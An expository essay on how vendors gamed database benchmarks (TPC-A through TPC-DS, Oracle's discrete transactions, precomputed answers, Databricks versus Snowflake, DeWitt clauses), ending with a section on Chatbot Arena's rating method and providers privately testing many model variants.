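A second benchmark, TPC-B, followed in August 1990. It used the same transaction without the network and terminals, much as TP1 had. Opponents within the council predicted that it would produce artificially high speeds and low prices. Database companies and server makers wanted it anyway, because they did not sell complete systems with terminals, and they won the vote.

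### The rise in scores

The first TPC-A results appeared in July 1990, and vendors published about 300 before the council retired the benchmark in 1995. Its successor, TPC-C, approved in July 1992, simulates a company that takes, bills and delivers orders. It mixes five kinds of transaction, and its score, tpmC, is the number of new orders processed per minute. Shanley gives the first and best results for both benchmarks. Each whole-system price below is the system's score multiplied by its price per unit of score.

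| | First result | Highest result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-A speed | 33 tpsA | 3,692 tpsA | about 110 times faster |
| TPC-A price per tpsA | $25,500 | $4,873 | about 5 times cheaper |
| Price of the whole TPC-A system | $0.84 million | $18 million | about 21 times dearer |
| TPC-C speed | 54 tpmC (September 1992) | 52,871 tpmC (January 1998) | about 980 times faster |
| TPC-C price per tpmC | about $3,500 | $135 | about 26 times cheaper |
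| Price of the whole TPC-C system | $0.19 million | $7.1 million | about 38 times dearer |

The price of the first TPC-C result, about $3,500 per tpmC, is a correction. Shanley gives it as $188,562 per tpmC, which would put a small machine at over $10 million. That figure is almost certainly the price of the whole system, and dividing it by the system's throughput of 54 tpmC gives the corrected price.

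Much of the rise in speed came from testing much bigger machines. The TPC-A record holder was about 110 times as fast as the first entrant but cost about 21 times as much, so reported speed per dollar rose by a factor of about five. On TPC-C, reported speed rose by a factor of 980, and speed per dollar by a factor of 26.

Raab, who was the technical editor of the TPC-C standard, gives figures in *TPC-C* that depend less on a single record. He averages the five best results in each half-year from 1994 to 1997 and finds that speed rose sixtyfold and the price per tpmC fell twentyfold.

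Shanley asks whether real-world performance rose as fast as the top TPC-A scores, and answers no. The history gives four reasons for the rise:

- Companies ran the first tests for bragging rights and hardly optimised them, so the starting point was low.
- Hardware and software really did improve.
- The benchmark exposed performance bugs, which vendors fixed.
- Vendors learned from one another how best to run the test.

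The first and last of these reflect skill at the test, or the lack of it, and gave customers nothing. The second gave them faster systems. The third is in between, because a repair helps only customers whose work uses the repaired part of the product.

Most customers who ran simple transactions probably benefited from the work vendors did to raise their scores. DeWitt and Levine give the example of stored procedures, which the database company Sybase introduced. A stored procedure ran a whole DebitCredit transaction inside the database, which cut the exchanges of messages between program and database from four to one. Sybase gained a large lead, and its competitors had to copy the feature. Hal Berenson, who worked on DEC's own database, made a broader claim in a newsgroup post (Berenson 1993). He credited TPC-A and TPC-B with roughly a tenfold improvement since 1987 in the work needed for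 simple queries, in crash recovery and in disk access, and wrote that nearly every customer application had benefited. He also thought these benefits had more or less ended by 1993. He wrote that vendors had "cracked" the two tests and that the scores no longer predicted how customers' applications would perform.

Results that Raab collected in February 1993 for machines tested on both TPC-A and TPC-C provide some evidence for this. IBM's RS/6000 Model 570 scored 128.5 tpsA and Hewlett-Packard's Model H40 scored 74.9, so IBM's machine was 71% faster on the old test. On TPC-C, the Hewlett-Packard machine was 14% faster. Both tests were supposed to represent transaction processing, but a buyer would have picked a different machine depending on which results he read. Raab lists only five machines, though, and the difference may partly reflect how much effort each company had put into the new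 test.

Gray (2005), in *A "Measure of Transaction Processing" 20 Years Later*, tried to remove part of the hardware's contribution by dividing TPC-C scores by processor clock speed. For Microsoft's database on ordinary PC processors, the adjusted score climbed steeply for about three years, then declined gradually from 1998. Gray calls the climb a learning curve. But the adjusted score rises both when engineers make the database faster for everyone and when they find better settings for the test, so we cannot tell from it how much customers gained.

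Nobody seems to have measured how much each of Shanley's four causes contributed, and I doubt the published results would allow it. The fall in price per transaction is a better starting point than the record speeds, but an unknown part of that fall came from vendors getting better at the test. According to Raab, by 1998 vendors had already made most of the easy software improvements to suit TPC-C, and performance engineers were using bigger hardware and optimising for the benchmark rather than for real-life operations.

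### Challenges and advertising

The TPC began with rules for running a test but almost none for dealing with a vendor who broke them. Rivals began complaining as soon as the first results appeared. During 1990 and 1991, the TPC assigned its Technical Advisory Board to investigate these complaints. Anyone could challenge a published result. The board studied the challenge and made a recommendation, and the full council voted on it. If the council found a serious breach, it removed the result from the official list.

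Withdrawing a result took time, and vendors could advertise it until then. In 2000, Computerworld's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating* reported that the council had withdrawn a record of 227,079 tpmC as non-compliant. Microsoft had been promoting it for five months.

Companies could also exaggerate valid results in their advertising, a practice people in the industry called benchmarketing. In June 1991, the TPC adopted fair-use rules that required companies to state results accurately in advertisements, include everything a reader needed, and take care not to damage the integrity of the results. The TPC could order companies to retract claims and could fine them.

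Shanley thinks the rules stopped the most blatant abuses, such as claiming a TPC result that did not exist, but concedes that journalists, analysts and users still felt the council had not gone far enough. They could hardly judge, because the council punished offenders in private. It did not publicly reprimand a company for a fair-use violation until 2009, when it fined Oracle for advertising that it was faster than IBM, based on a TPC-C result Oracle did not yet have. A TPC spokesman told eWeek that the council had fined other companies before without announcing it.

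### Oracle's discrete transactions

The council's worst crisis was over discrete transactions, a new option in Oracle's database that broke none of the council's rules. Oracle released version 7 of the database in June 1992, and the company and its hardware partners published a series of benchmark results to go with it. The first, which Druker (1992) of Oracle posted as a press release, was 107 tpsA, the highest for any database on that model of Sun computer. Many of the results relied on discrete transactions.

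Oracle's database normally saves the old version of a record before changing it, so that a long report running at the time can get consistent figures without holding up other users. But saving old versions takes processing time. A discrete transaction saves none. The database keeps all the changes in memory until the end and then applies them at once.

Levine's *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992) listed the drawbacks of discrete transactions, several of them quoted from Oracle's own manual. A discrete transaction could not see its own changes. It could change each block of storage only once, so programmers had to know how the database physically arranged the records. Worst of all, a long report would fail with an error if it reached a record changed by a discrete transaction, although running reports alongside updates was one of Oracle's main selling points.

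None of this mattered in TPC-A, which changes one account, one teller and one branch, adds a line to a history file, and includes no reports. The only difficulty was that the transaction had to return the new account balance but could not read it. The testers got around this with a trigger, a small program that the database runs automatically when a record changes.

Levine noted that the TPC-B score of one DEC computer had risen from 153 to 315 when the testers moved from Oracle 6 to Oracle 7. He did not attribute the whole gain to discrete transactions. The testers had also changed how the program looked up accounts, and Oracle had probably made the database faster in other ways.

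The argument stayed in newsgroups until April 1993, when the Standish Group, a small consulting firm in Massachusetts, published a report called *The Foul Flag Flies for Oracle*. According to Tech Monitor's summary, the option removed many of the database's integrity features and kept just enough to pass TPC-A. Few if any customers could use it, so Standish concluded that Oracle had built it solely for the benchmark, making it what the industry called a "benchmark special". The report also criticised the hardware makers that had published results with the option, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC.

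Oracle accused Standish of defamation and trade libel. According to Tech Monitor, it argued that it had followed the TPC's rules and that the option was a legitimate choice for customers who specialised in transaction processing. The manual does recommend discrete transactions to "sophisticated users with large databases, where speed is the most critical factor". Oracle also pointed out that the rules did not mention benchmark specials.

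There was a rumour that Tandem, an Oracle competitor, was paying Standish. Levine worked for Tandem too, though he wrote that his opinions were his own. This is a reason to be careful with the accusation of bad faith, but the technical case rested largely on Oracle's own documentation.

Berenson, who worked for Oracle's competitor DEC, partly defended Oracle in July 1993. He wrote that its results were completely valid under the rules and that the council had rejected the only challenge to them. He thought a ban on benchmark specials would be hard to apply, because DEC's database also had tuning features that suited only a narrow range of work. He asked how a vendor would prove that a feature was genuine, and whether one customer using it would be enough, or two, or ten.

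He was less detached in a later blog post, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007). He recalls being incensed because nobody at DEC could think of a real application for the option, and says DEC pushed hard for a ban. He also admits that DEC itself was "pushing the limit at every opportunity". DEC's test for a new feature was whether some class of real applications could use it.

Discrete transactions seem to fail that test, or nearly fail it. Richard Finkelstein (1994), an independent consultant, wrote that he had never come across anyone who used them. He also claimed, wrongly, that the option did no logging; Oracle's manual describes how it wrote the log needed to recover from a crash. He advised buyers to ignore TPC results altogether. Green (1994), a product manager at Oracle's rival Informix, called this irresponsible and replied that almost everyone accepted the newer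 TPC-C results as sound.

The TPC never ruled on whether the option was a benchmark special.

### Clause 0.2 and the auditors

In September 1993, the council passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits any product, technology or price "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and which has no corresponding use in real applications. The clause became part of TPC-C in October 1993 and took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994.

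The clause deals with Berenson's objection by having judges weigh a list of questions instead of applying a fixed test. The TPC (2010) still included the list in its TPC-C rules. Is the feature generally available, documented and supported? Do restrictions on its use make it impractical outside the benchmark? Does it exploit the limited nature of the test? Does it require unusual expertise? How many customers in that market use it, if any? A feature can fail some of these and still be acceptable. To rule a feature a benchmark special, the judges need only find that the greater weight of the evidence supports that conclusion.

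Discrete transactions would have done badly on most of these questions but fairly well on the first, since Oracle sold the option to everyone and described it in the manual. Rather than have the option judged, Oracle withdrew all of its results by October 1994, more than two years after publishing the first of them. Finkelstein had complained in March 1994 that Oracle was still using its TPC-A results "to the hilt" to sell its database.

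The council also made independent audits compulsory in late 1993. It had always recommended them, but now an auditor certified by the TPC had to approve each result before the vendor could submit or publicise it.

This would not have prevented the Oracle affair on its own, because auditors had already approved the disputed results. An auditor checks a test against the rules, and in 1992 the rules did not prohibit what Oracle had done. Shanley considers the new system very effective, but does not say how many bad results the auditors stopped. They did not stop all of them, as Microsoft's record in 2000 showed. DeWitt and Levine wrote in 2008 that rumours of benchmark specials were still common.

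Vendors optimised their prices as well as their speeds. When the rules required them to include the cost of terminals, they found or created unusually cheap ones, according to IT Jungle (2004). Raab writes that every TPC-C entrant eventually priced the same model, the cheapest on the market, and that terminals still made up a substantial part of the total price. The council removed terminals from the TPC-C price in February 1995. Large discounts were harder to deal with. The TPC-A version of Clause 0.2 treated discounts of more than 25% on small orders, or 50% on large ones, as suspect, but IT Jungle reports that vendors were still taking 40% to 50% off the price of large systems a decade later.

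DeWitt and Levine write that for ten years the main database companies concentrated so completely on TPC-A and TPC-B that they mostly neglected complex queries, such as those a retailer might use to analyse a year of sales. Auditors could not have found this neglect in a disclosure report. DeWitt and Levine call improvements in query optimisation, the part of a database that decides how to carry out such a query, "essentially non-existent". Teradata, which had specialised in this work, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses. DeWitt and Levine offer this account as their own judgement and give no measurements, and other companies might have left that market to Teradata even without the benchmarks. The TPC approved its first benchmark for complex queries, TPC-D, in April 1994.

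## Case history and workload measurement: the TPC's decision-support benchmarks

TPC-D tested work that the database companies had neglected while they competed on TPC-A and TPC-B. It represented decision support, in which managers and analysts ran large queries on past records. One of its queries counted orders that arrived late, and another calculated how much more a wholesaler would have earned without certain discounts. The version 2.1 specification (TPC, 1998) dates the first public release to 5 May 1995, so the April 1994 date in some later accounts is probably a year too early.

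The first version had 17 queries and two functions that added and deleted orders. The TPC published the exact wording of every query except for a few values, such as a year or a region, which a program filled in at random. By the end of 1998, vendors had learned to work out several of the answers before the test began.

### Storing the answer to Query 5

Query 5 helps an imaginary wholesaler decide whether to open local distribution centres. For one region and one year, it adds up, nation by nation, the revenue from sales in which the customer and the supplier were in the same nation. A database that has made no preparations answers it like this, taking Asia in 1994 as the example:

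1. Find every order that customers placed in 1994.
2. Find the lines of each order, one for each product sold.
3. Look up the nation of the customer and the nation of the supplier.
4. Keep the line only if the two nations are the same and belong to Asia.
5. Take the discount off the price, and add the result to that nation's total.
6. Sort the nations by revenue.

An order line for $1,000 at a 10% discount, from a Japanese supplier to a Japanese customer, adds $900 to Japan's total. Computing the total takes a lot of work because the one-terabyte version of the database holds about 6 billion order lines, 1.5 billion orders and 150 million customers.

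But Query 5 has only 25 possible versions, because the program randomly picks one of five regions and one of five years. All the answers come from 125 totals, one for each of the database's 25 nations in each of the five years. A vendor could have the database calculate these totals while loading the data and keep them as a materialised view, a stored query result that the database updates when the underlying records change. When Query 5 arrives, the database matches it to the stored totals, fetches the few it needs and sorts them.

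The rules allowed stored totals as long as the database managed them itself, used them without any change to the query's wording, and corrected them whenever an order changed. Most of the work moved into the loading phase, which the speed scores did not cover.

Stored answers also had an outsized effect on the score. TPC-D's single-user score was

power = 3,600 × database size in gigabytes ÷ geometric mean of the 19 running times in seconds

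where the 19 times are those of the 17 queries and the two update functions, and the geometric mean is the nineteenth root of their product. Suppose all 19 take 100 seconds, and a vendor then cuts four queries to one second each. The total time falls from 1,900 seconds to 1,504, so the system does about 26% more work per hour. The score rises by a factor of 2.6. Nambiar and Poess, in *The Making of TPC-DS*, a 2006 paper, write that this out-of-proportion gain spurred vendors to develop stored summaries in the first place.

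### The million-dollar query

In November 1998, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, built a publicity contest around Query 5. According to Mullins, a database columnist, Ellison used the Comdex trade show to offer $1 million to anyone who could get Microsoft's new database, SQL Server 7.0, to run the query at even a hundredth of Oracle's speed. Oracle's published terms required a challenger to complete a full one-terabyte TPC-D benchmark, with an auditor and a full disclosure report, but only the Query 5 time counted towards the prize. Oracle's time was 71.5 seconds, so Microsoft's database had just under two hours to finish the query.

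| Company | Price of the system | Time for Query 5 | Complete TPC-D run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, November 1998 | $9.7 million | 71.5 seconds | Yes |
| IBM, January 1999 | $6.1 million | under 1 second | Yes |
| Microsoft, March 1999 | $0.6 million | 1.075 seconds | No |

ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999) reported that IBM, which Ellison had not challenged, beat Oracle's time on a cheaper system. IBM's database had almost certainly done most of the calculation in advance, because the system's 128 processors could hardly have done all of it in that time. One year's orders contain roughly a billion lines, or nearly eight million per processor. A 450 MHz processor would have had about 60 clock cycles for each line, far too few to find the line, the customer and the supplier.

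On 16 March, after Oracle had closed the contest, Microsoft (1999) announced that it had matched Oracle's performance for less than a sixteenth of the cost by taking "an alternative approach". It used OLAP Services, a companion program that calculates totals from the stored records and keeps them ready. Otey (1999), in *All's Fair?*, pointed out that this was not a real TPC-D benchmark and did not meet Oracle's terms. He also thought that Oracle had given itself an unfair advantage by choosing a query that suited its materialised views, in a benchmark that excluded Microsoft's equivalent.

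The contest therefore gave almost no information about how fast any of the three databases could compute an answer. With the totals already computed, a $600,000 machine was about as fast as a $6.1 million one. Al Hilwa, an analyst at Gartner, told ESJ that only a handful of installations in the world had any use for such a massive query. He usually ignored benchmark results, which he regarded as hype.

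### Whether precomputation was cheating

The case against the vendors rests on TPC-D's stated purpose, which was to represent ad hoc querying. In ad hoc querying, users send questions that nobody has anticipated, so an administrator can't store the answers in advance. Otey concluded that Oracle had followed the benchmark's rules but subverted its goal.

Materialised views, however, were very different from Oracle's discrete transactions, which an independent consultant had never found anyone using. Many companies run the same sales report every Monday, and a stored total is the right solution for them. Shanley (1999) wrote in *TPC Benchmark Status* that everyone who had discussed the technique in the council agreed it was valuable to customers. Clause 0.2, the TPC's ban on benchmark specials, would have allowed a feature with such an obvious use.

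The council's members were vendors selling this technology, so their agreement alone is weak evidence. Still, the feature has clear ordinary uses, which none of its critics here denied. It is harder to say whether the benchmark deserves credit for it. Shanley and the council thought that TPC-D had helped to bring the technique forward, as did Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle. But customers were also asking for faster Monday reports, and vendors might have built materialised views at about the same time without TPC-D.

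Precomputation ruined the score as a measure of ad hoc performance, even though it was not cheating. This is a fairly pure case of causal Goodhart. A short running time had been a sign that a database handled complicated queries well, until vendors found another way to produce short running times. A company with fixed reports could still learn something from the new scores, but one whose analysts asked new questions every day could be badly misled, especially if it compared a result from 1997 with one from late 1998.

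Shanley defended those comparisons by arguing that every vendor was free to use the new technique under the same rules. That is a reasonable answer to a vendor who complains of unfair treatment, but it doesn't help buyers who want to know whether the newer system is better at their kind of work.

### TPC-H and TPC-R

By early 1999, several TPC-D queries were taking almost no time to run. Version 2.0 of the benchmark described its queries as ad hoc, but the score no longer measured performance on ad hoc queries. The TPC first responded by changing the description. Version 2.1, which became mandatory that April, dropped the term "ad hoc" and described an environment in which people know the general form of most queries in advance.

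The council also asked its members to vote on splitting the benchmark in two. The measure got the required two-thirds majority, as Shanley reported in May 1999, and the TPC made TPC-D obsolete. Its replacements shared a database and a scoring formula:

- TPC-R represented business reporting. Vendors knew the queries and could store the answers.
- TPC-H represented ad hoc querying. Vendors could not use any structure that worked out answers while the data was loading, and they could not divide up the tables in ways that relied on knowing what was in them.

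The TPC also replaced TPC-D's two speed scores, one for a single user and one for several at once, with one number. Shanley conceded that the two scores measured different aspects of performance, but wrote that both vendors and users wanted one number.

Vendors never took much interest in TPC-R, and the TPC retired it in January 2006. This is odd, given how hard vendors had competed with stored answers under TPC-D. A likely explanation is that storing answers helped most while some competitors couldn't do it. Once everyone can, all the times approach zero and the benchmark is saturated.

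TPC-H survived, but the ban prevented only one way of raising scores. Its 22 queries were public, and Nambiar and Poess write that engineers could tune a database's query planning to those queries and raise its performance artificially. They also list ways the test had drifted from real use. Companies' databases had many more tables and columns than TPC-H's. Real sales cluster around holidays and popular products, whereas TPC-H's data was mostly uniform. At the largest size, the imaginary wholesaler sold 20 billion different parts to 15 billion customers. The ban on summary tables also made the test less realistic, because real companies use them.

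### TPC-DS and the vendors who ran parts of it

The TPC tried to solve both problems with TPC-DS, which models a retailer that sells through shops, a catalogue and a website. It has 99 queries with random values, 24 tables, and data with realistic seasonal peaks and common names. Nambiar and Poess expected its release in 2006, but it did not launch until 2012, as The Register reported in *New standard test of Big Data bang per system buck rolls out* (2012).

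The designers of TPC-DS dealt with stored answers by dividing the database. Vendors may build materialised views on the catalogue data, where the queries stand for routine reports, but not on the shop and website data, where the queries stand for ad hoc work. One score can therefore cover both kinds of customer. The ad hoc queries are still public and, as Nambiar and Poess acknowledge of any benchmark, people know them in advance except for the values filled in at the last moment. TPC-DS does not prevent vendors from tuning for its 99 queries, but doing so takes more effort than tuning for the 22 in TPC-H, and the result is more likely to help with other queries too.

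The test's difficulty also gave vendors a reason to run only parts of it. Companies selling databases for very large clusters of machines liked its queries and data. But according to insideHPC's *TPC-DS 2.0* (2015), none of them completed the full first version, most likely because their products could not meet all the requirements or performed poorly. They published figures for selected queries instead. Meikel Poess complained to BigDATAwire that "they're cherry picking the queries they run best" and that some also changed the rules and invented their own scores. The TPC responded with a second version that these products could run more easily.

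### Databricks and Snowflake

Databricks and its rival Snowflake sell data warehouses (databases for decision support) that run on rented cloud computers. On 2 November 2021, Databricks announced a record on TPC-DS, set in a complete run on 100 terabytes of data. Its system scored 32,941,245 queries per hour, a composite figure rather than a literal count, and cost $5.19 million over three years (Databricks, 2021). Francois Raab, the former technical editor of TPC-C, audited the result.

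Databricks correctly advertised this as 2.2 times the previous record. The TPC's list of results shows that the earlier record holder, Alibaba, had scored 14,861,137 at $175.23 per thousand units of score, against $157.57 for Databricks. Alibaba's system therefore cost about $2.6 million, half as much as Databricks's. As with the TPC-A records of the 1990s, most of the improvement came from testing a bigger system, and performance per dollar rose by about 11%.

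Alibaba's was the only other result of that size on the list. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021) noted that most of the popular cloud warehouses had no published TPC-DS result. To compare itself with Snowflake, Databricks used a separate Barcelona Supercomputing Center study that no TPC auditor had checked. According to the press release in Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021), Databricks was 2.7 times as fast as Snowflake at less than a tenth of the cost.

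Ten days later, Snowflake's founders replied in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). They had run the 99 queries themselves, one after another.

| | Time for the 99 queries | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, as Databricks reported it | more than twice Snowflake's own figure | $1,791 |
| Snowflake, as Snowflake reported it | 3,760 seconds | $267 |
| Databricks, from its audited run | 3,527 seconds | $275 |

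Databricks' and Snowflake's figures for the cost of running the same queries on Snowflake differ by a factor of 6.7. Running time accounts for a factor of just over two. The rest must come from prices and machine sizes, and Snowflake said that Databricks didn't need to assume the more expensive Enterprise Edition.

Snowflake's own test also had weaknesses. Snowflake reported the better of two successive runs, though it said the benefit was only about 5%. The test covered one user's queries, whereas the official score also covers several users at once and data updates. It also used a copy of the database that Snowflake had already built and shared with every customer, so nobody had to load the data.

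Databricks replied on 15 November under a title ending "Not So Fast!", according to Rickard's *The Collision Course of Databricks and Snowflake*. Its objection, as summarised in Cusack's *And The Winner Of The Cloud Data Warehouse Benchmark War Is…Nobody*, was that Snowflake had tested on tuned data instead of the raw output of the TPC's generator. Cusack worked for Yellowbrick, which competed with both companies, and his summary does not establish how much the tuning affected the results. Vendors had similarly moved work into the loading phase under TPC-D, and they have an incentive to do so whenever a benchmark starts timing after loading.

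Snowflake did not dispute the audited time of 3,527 seconds and used it in its own comparison. The companies disagreed only about unaudited figures that each had produced or promoted. An audited Snowflake result would probably have settled most of the dispute.

Snowflake refused on principle to submit a result. Its founders recalled fighting the benchmark war of twenty years earlier, when vendors added special settings to gain a fraction of a percent on the test. These settings made products more complicated and did little for customers, or even slowed their work. Benoit Dageville, one of the founders, told SiliconANGLE (2021) that the TPC had once been important but was "not really relevant now". Adam Prout, chief technology officer of the database company SingleStore, took a middle position. In *The TPC-DS Benchmarking Showdown*, Prout (2021) called decent results on TPC-H and TPC-DS "table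 stakes", the minimum a product needs for buyers to consider it.

A company may think a benchmark is worthless and still feel it has to answer a bad score. In June 2026 Snowflake was drawn into a dispute with Databricks over TPC-H figures, again because of a comparison that Databricks had published. Databricks had listed a Snowflake product as failing to run at one terabyte. Snowflake's *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* responded by reporting a time of 28.2 seconds, against 71 seconds for the Databricks product.

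TPC's *All Results* (2026) lists Tencent first at 100 terabytes, with a score of 653,611,141, about twenty times the Databricks score. The ratio doesn't measure five years of progress, because Tencent ran version 4 of TPC-DS and Databricks ran version 3, and the TPC warns that results from different major versions are not comparable.

### DeWitt clauses

Customers could have settled some of these arguments by publishing their own measurements, but many database contracts forbid this through a DeWitt clause, named after the researcher whose benchmark provoked the first such bans. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) traces the story back to 1982. A customer bound by the clause may test two products on its own records and choose the better one, but may not tell anyone else the results.

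Vendors argue that benchmarking is difficult, that outsiders will do it badly, and that their mistakes will mislead other customers. They are partly right, because a tester who leaves out an index (a structure that lets the database find records without reading the whole table) can make a good product look very slow. *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (Small Datum, 2021) accepts that benchmarking is hard and that people will get it wrong, but treats the concern for misled customers as a bad-faith argument. The vendors' own figures in the Snowflake dispute differed by a factor of 6.7, which hardly suggests that customers are safer when only vendors publish.

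Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause on 8 November 2021, six days after announcing its record, when inviting comparisons suited its interests. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, called such clauses bad for customers and innovation. Snowflake changed its policy within days, and both companies now asked testers to disclose enough for others to repeat the test.

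Some of the other clauses may have survived through inertia. DeWitt later worked on Microsoft's SQL Server, and in a 2018 comment on Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* he recalled that everyone in a discussion there favoured removing the clause named after him, but nobody followed up. He added that, as far as he could tell, several of Amazon's database services had no such clause. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

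### Repeated queries in customers' logs

A cloud vendor runs its customers' databases on its own machines, so it can record how they are used. Amazon, Snowflake, Meta, Microsoft and Google have published descriptions of such records. In *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, a 2026 paper for the database conference CIDR, Marcus, Tao and colleagues conclude from this work that the TPC's benchmarks are "drastically different" from what vendors observe. They cite *Why TPC is not enough*, an analysis of Amazon's Redshift warehouse.

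Of these differences, they examine repetition most closely. They collected figures for eight vendors' analytical databases and found that 58% to 75% of queries in a typical week were repeats. A study of Microsoft's SCOPE system found nearly 95%. Much of this repetition comes from dashboards and scheduled reports.

In 1999 the council treated ad hoc work as the original and proper subject of the benchmark, and TPC-H, the ad hoc version, is the one that lasted. Yet most of the queries in the vendors' records are of the kind that TPC-R represented, where it makes sense to store answers. Storing answers, the technique that undermined TPC-D, may well have suited most of customers' queries. Those queries may not have accounted for most of the computing time, though, since one unexpected query can take longer than a thousand whose answers are stored.

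### The survivorship objection

Marcus and colleagues doubt that the records show what customers want. A vendor's log contains only the queries customers ran on its product. If a query is too slow, the customer rewrites it, gets the information another way, or does without, and the log has no record of this. They compare this to the Second World War study of bullet holes in returning aircraft. The holes showed where a plane could be hit and still get home, so the armour belonged in the places without holes.

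On this view, repetition might be high partly because vendors have made repeated queries fast and left new ones slow. The ideal test would be to slow down one kind of query and see whether customers switched to the other. No vendor seemed willing to try it, so Marcus and colleagues instead compared the startup time of each of the eight existing databases with its share of repeated queries. Startup time is the time a database needs to prepare a query it has not seen before.

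Databases with higher startup costs had more repetition. Startup cost accounted for 64% of the variation in repetition between products (R² = 0.643, p = 0.017), but with only eight products, one or two unusual ones could change that figure a great deal. The sample was also not random, because the researchers used whichever vendors' data they could get, combining public reports, private correspondence and their own measurements. They don't name the products, and cite a law article on DeWitt clauses to explain why, so readers can't check the points on the graph.

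The direction of causation is also uncertain. Customers may have changed their queries to suit the product, or customers with repetitive work may have chosen products that were good at it. Either would make a log a poor guide to what customers in general need. Even the databases with almost no startup overhead had fairly high repetition, so repeated queries are a majority with or without this effect, which changes only the size of that majority.

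The second piece of evidence comes from an unnamed vendor's product. In the 2010s, a summer intern at the vendor greatly sped up rollup queries, which total the same figures by year, month and day at once. Only about 2% of customers used them, so an engineer looking for common queries to improve would never have picked them. In the 16 weeks after the release, the share of customers using them rose to about 6%.

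The threefold rise is consistent with customers having avoided the feature because it was slow. But some may have tried it only because they learned about it from the release notes, according to the paper. The case also covers just one feature on one platform, and 94% of customers still did not use it. It shows that logs can miss demand, but it can't tell us how much they usually miss.

Together, the two cases suggest a feedback loop. Engineers see that most queries are repeats, so they make repeats faster, sometimes at the expense of new queries. Customers notice and send more repeats, so the engineers' decision appears correct when they check the next log. Asking customers what they want only partly solves this problem, because they tend to ask for faster and cheaper ways to do the work they already do.

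Marcus and colleagues think that what customers run is still strongly correlated with what they want, and that working from real records is a big step up from arbitrary assumptions, so they do not want researchers to go back to synthetic tests. But their objection does mean that a benchmark built from customers' logs would reflect the strengths and weaknesses of the product that produced them. A company that chooses a new database by replaying last year's queries has the same problem. The replay leaves out whatever its analysts gave up trying to do on the old database, and those tasks may be why they want to replace it.

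## Observing a live AI leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena also takes its tasks from users, but it sends each one to two competing products. The user then votes for one of the two anonymous answers or declares a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. Visitors can ask whatever they like, so developers have no fixed set of questions to train on. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

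### How votes become a rating

Ranking models by their share of wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena avoids this with the Bradley–Terry model. If each AI model's strength is a positive number π, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

and the ratings come from the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Suppose A has won 60 of 100 battles (Arena's word for a single comparison) against B, B has won 75 of 100 against C, and A and C have never been compared. If C's strength is 1, B's is 3, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75%, and A's is 4.5, because 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 3) is 60%. The formula predicts that A beats C 82% of the time. On the published scale, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, so if C's score is 1,000, B's is 1,191 and A's is 1,261.

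Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 70 of 100 battles. No three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the best fit is a compromise. A drops to 1,187, and B drops 41 points to 1,150 even though it hasn't played another battle. These ratings imply that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 75%.

Every rating depends on the whole network of battles, so the method works only under certain conditions, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* sets out. The battles must be an unbiased sample. The kinds of prompt must stay the same, or a win over a common opponent last year won't be comparable with a win this year. The battles must also connect every model to every other, at least indirectly.

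It is also easy to overestimate what a difference in rating means. Voters prefer the higher-rated model 51.4% of the time when it leads by 10 points, and 64% of the time when it leads by 100.

### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to get fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants of a model. Cohere therefore had both a grievance and a commercial interest, but most of the battle data came from Arena's public releases, so other people can check those counts.

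Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, they counted ten from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic labs. Meta tested its 27 in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and it had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Some of these attributions may be wrong, since models can answer inconsistently when asked who made them. Arena's published reply disputed many of the paper's claims, but not the count of 27.

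Providers could test all their variants and publish only the best one's score. As the earlier calculation for 27 equal variants showed, this adds some luck to the published score, but the two sides disagree about how much. The paper simulates a family of variants and reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. The same assumptions could not produce both figures. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily.

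Arena's objection is correct, and its estimate that the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points is plausible. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would on average be rated about 14 points too high. This gain is small, but the ratings of the top models are close together. If the first model beats the twentieth only 58% of the time, as Hays and colleagues reported, about 56 points separate them, and an 11-point gain would move a model up about four places.

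The researchers also tried private testing. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images and text, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of around 20 points, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a provider who can choose which score to publish will publish the luckier one. With margins this wide, the better score of two identical copies would on average be about 6 points too high. The researchers used only two copies, to limit the demand on voters' time, so their 17-point gap illustrates the problem but is too little evidence to estimate its usual size. Arena also complained that the paper left out the margins of error, which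 the revised version of May 2025 includes.

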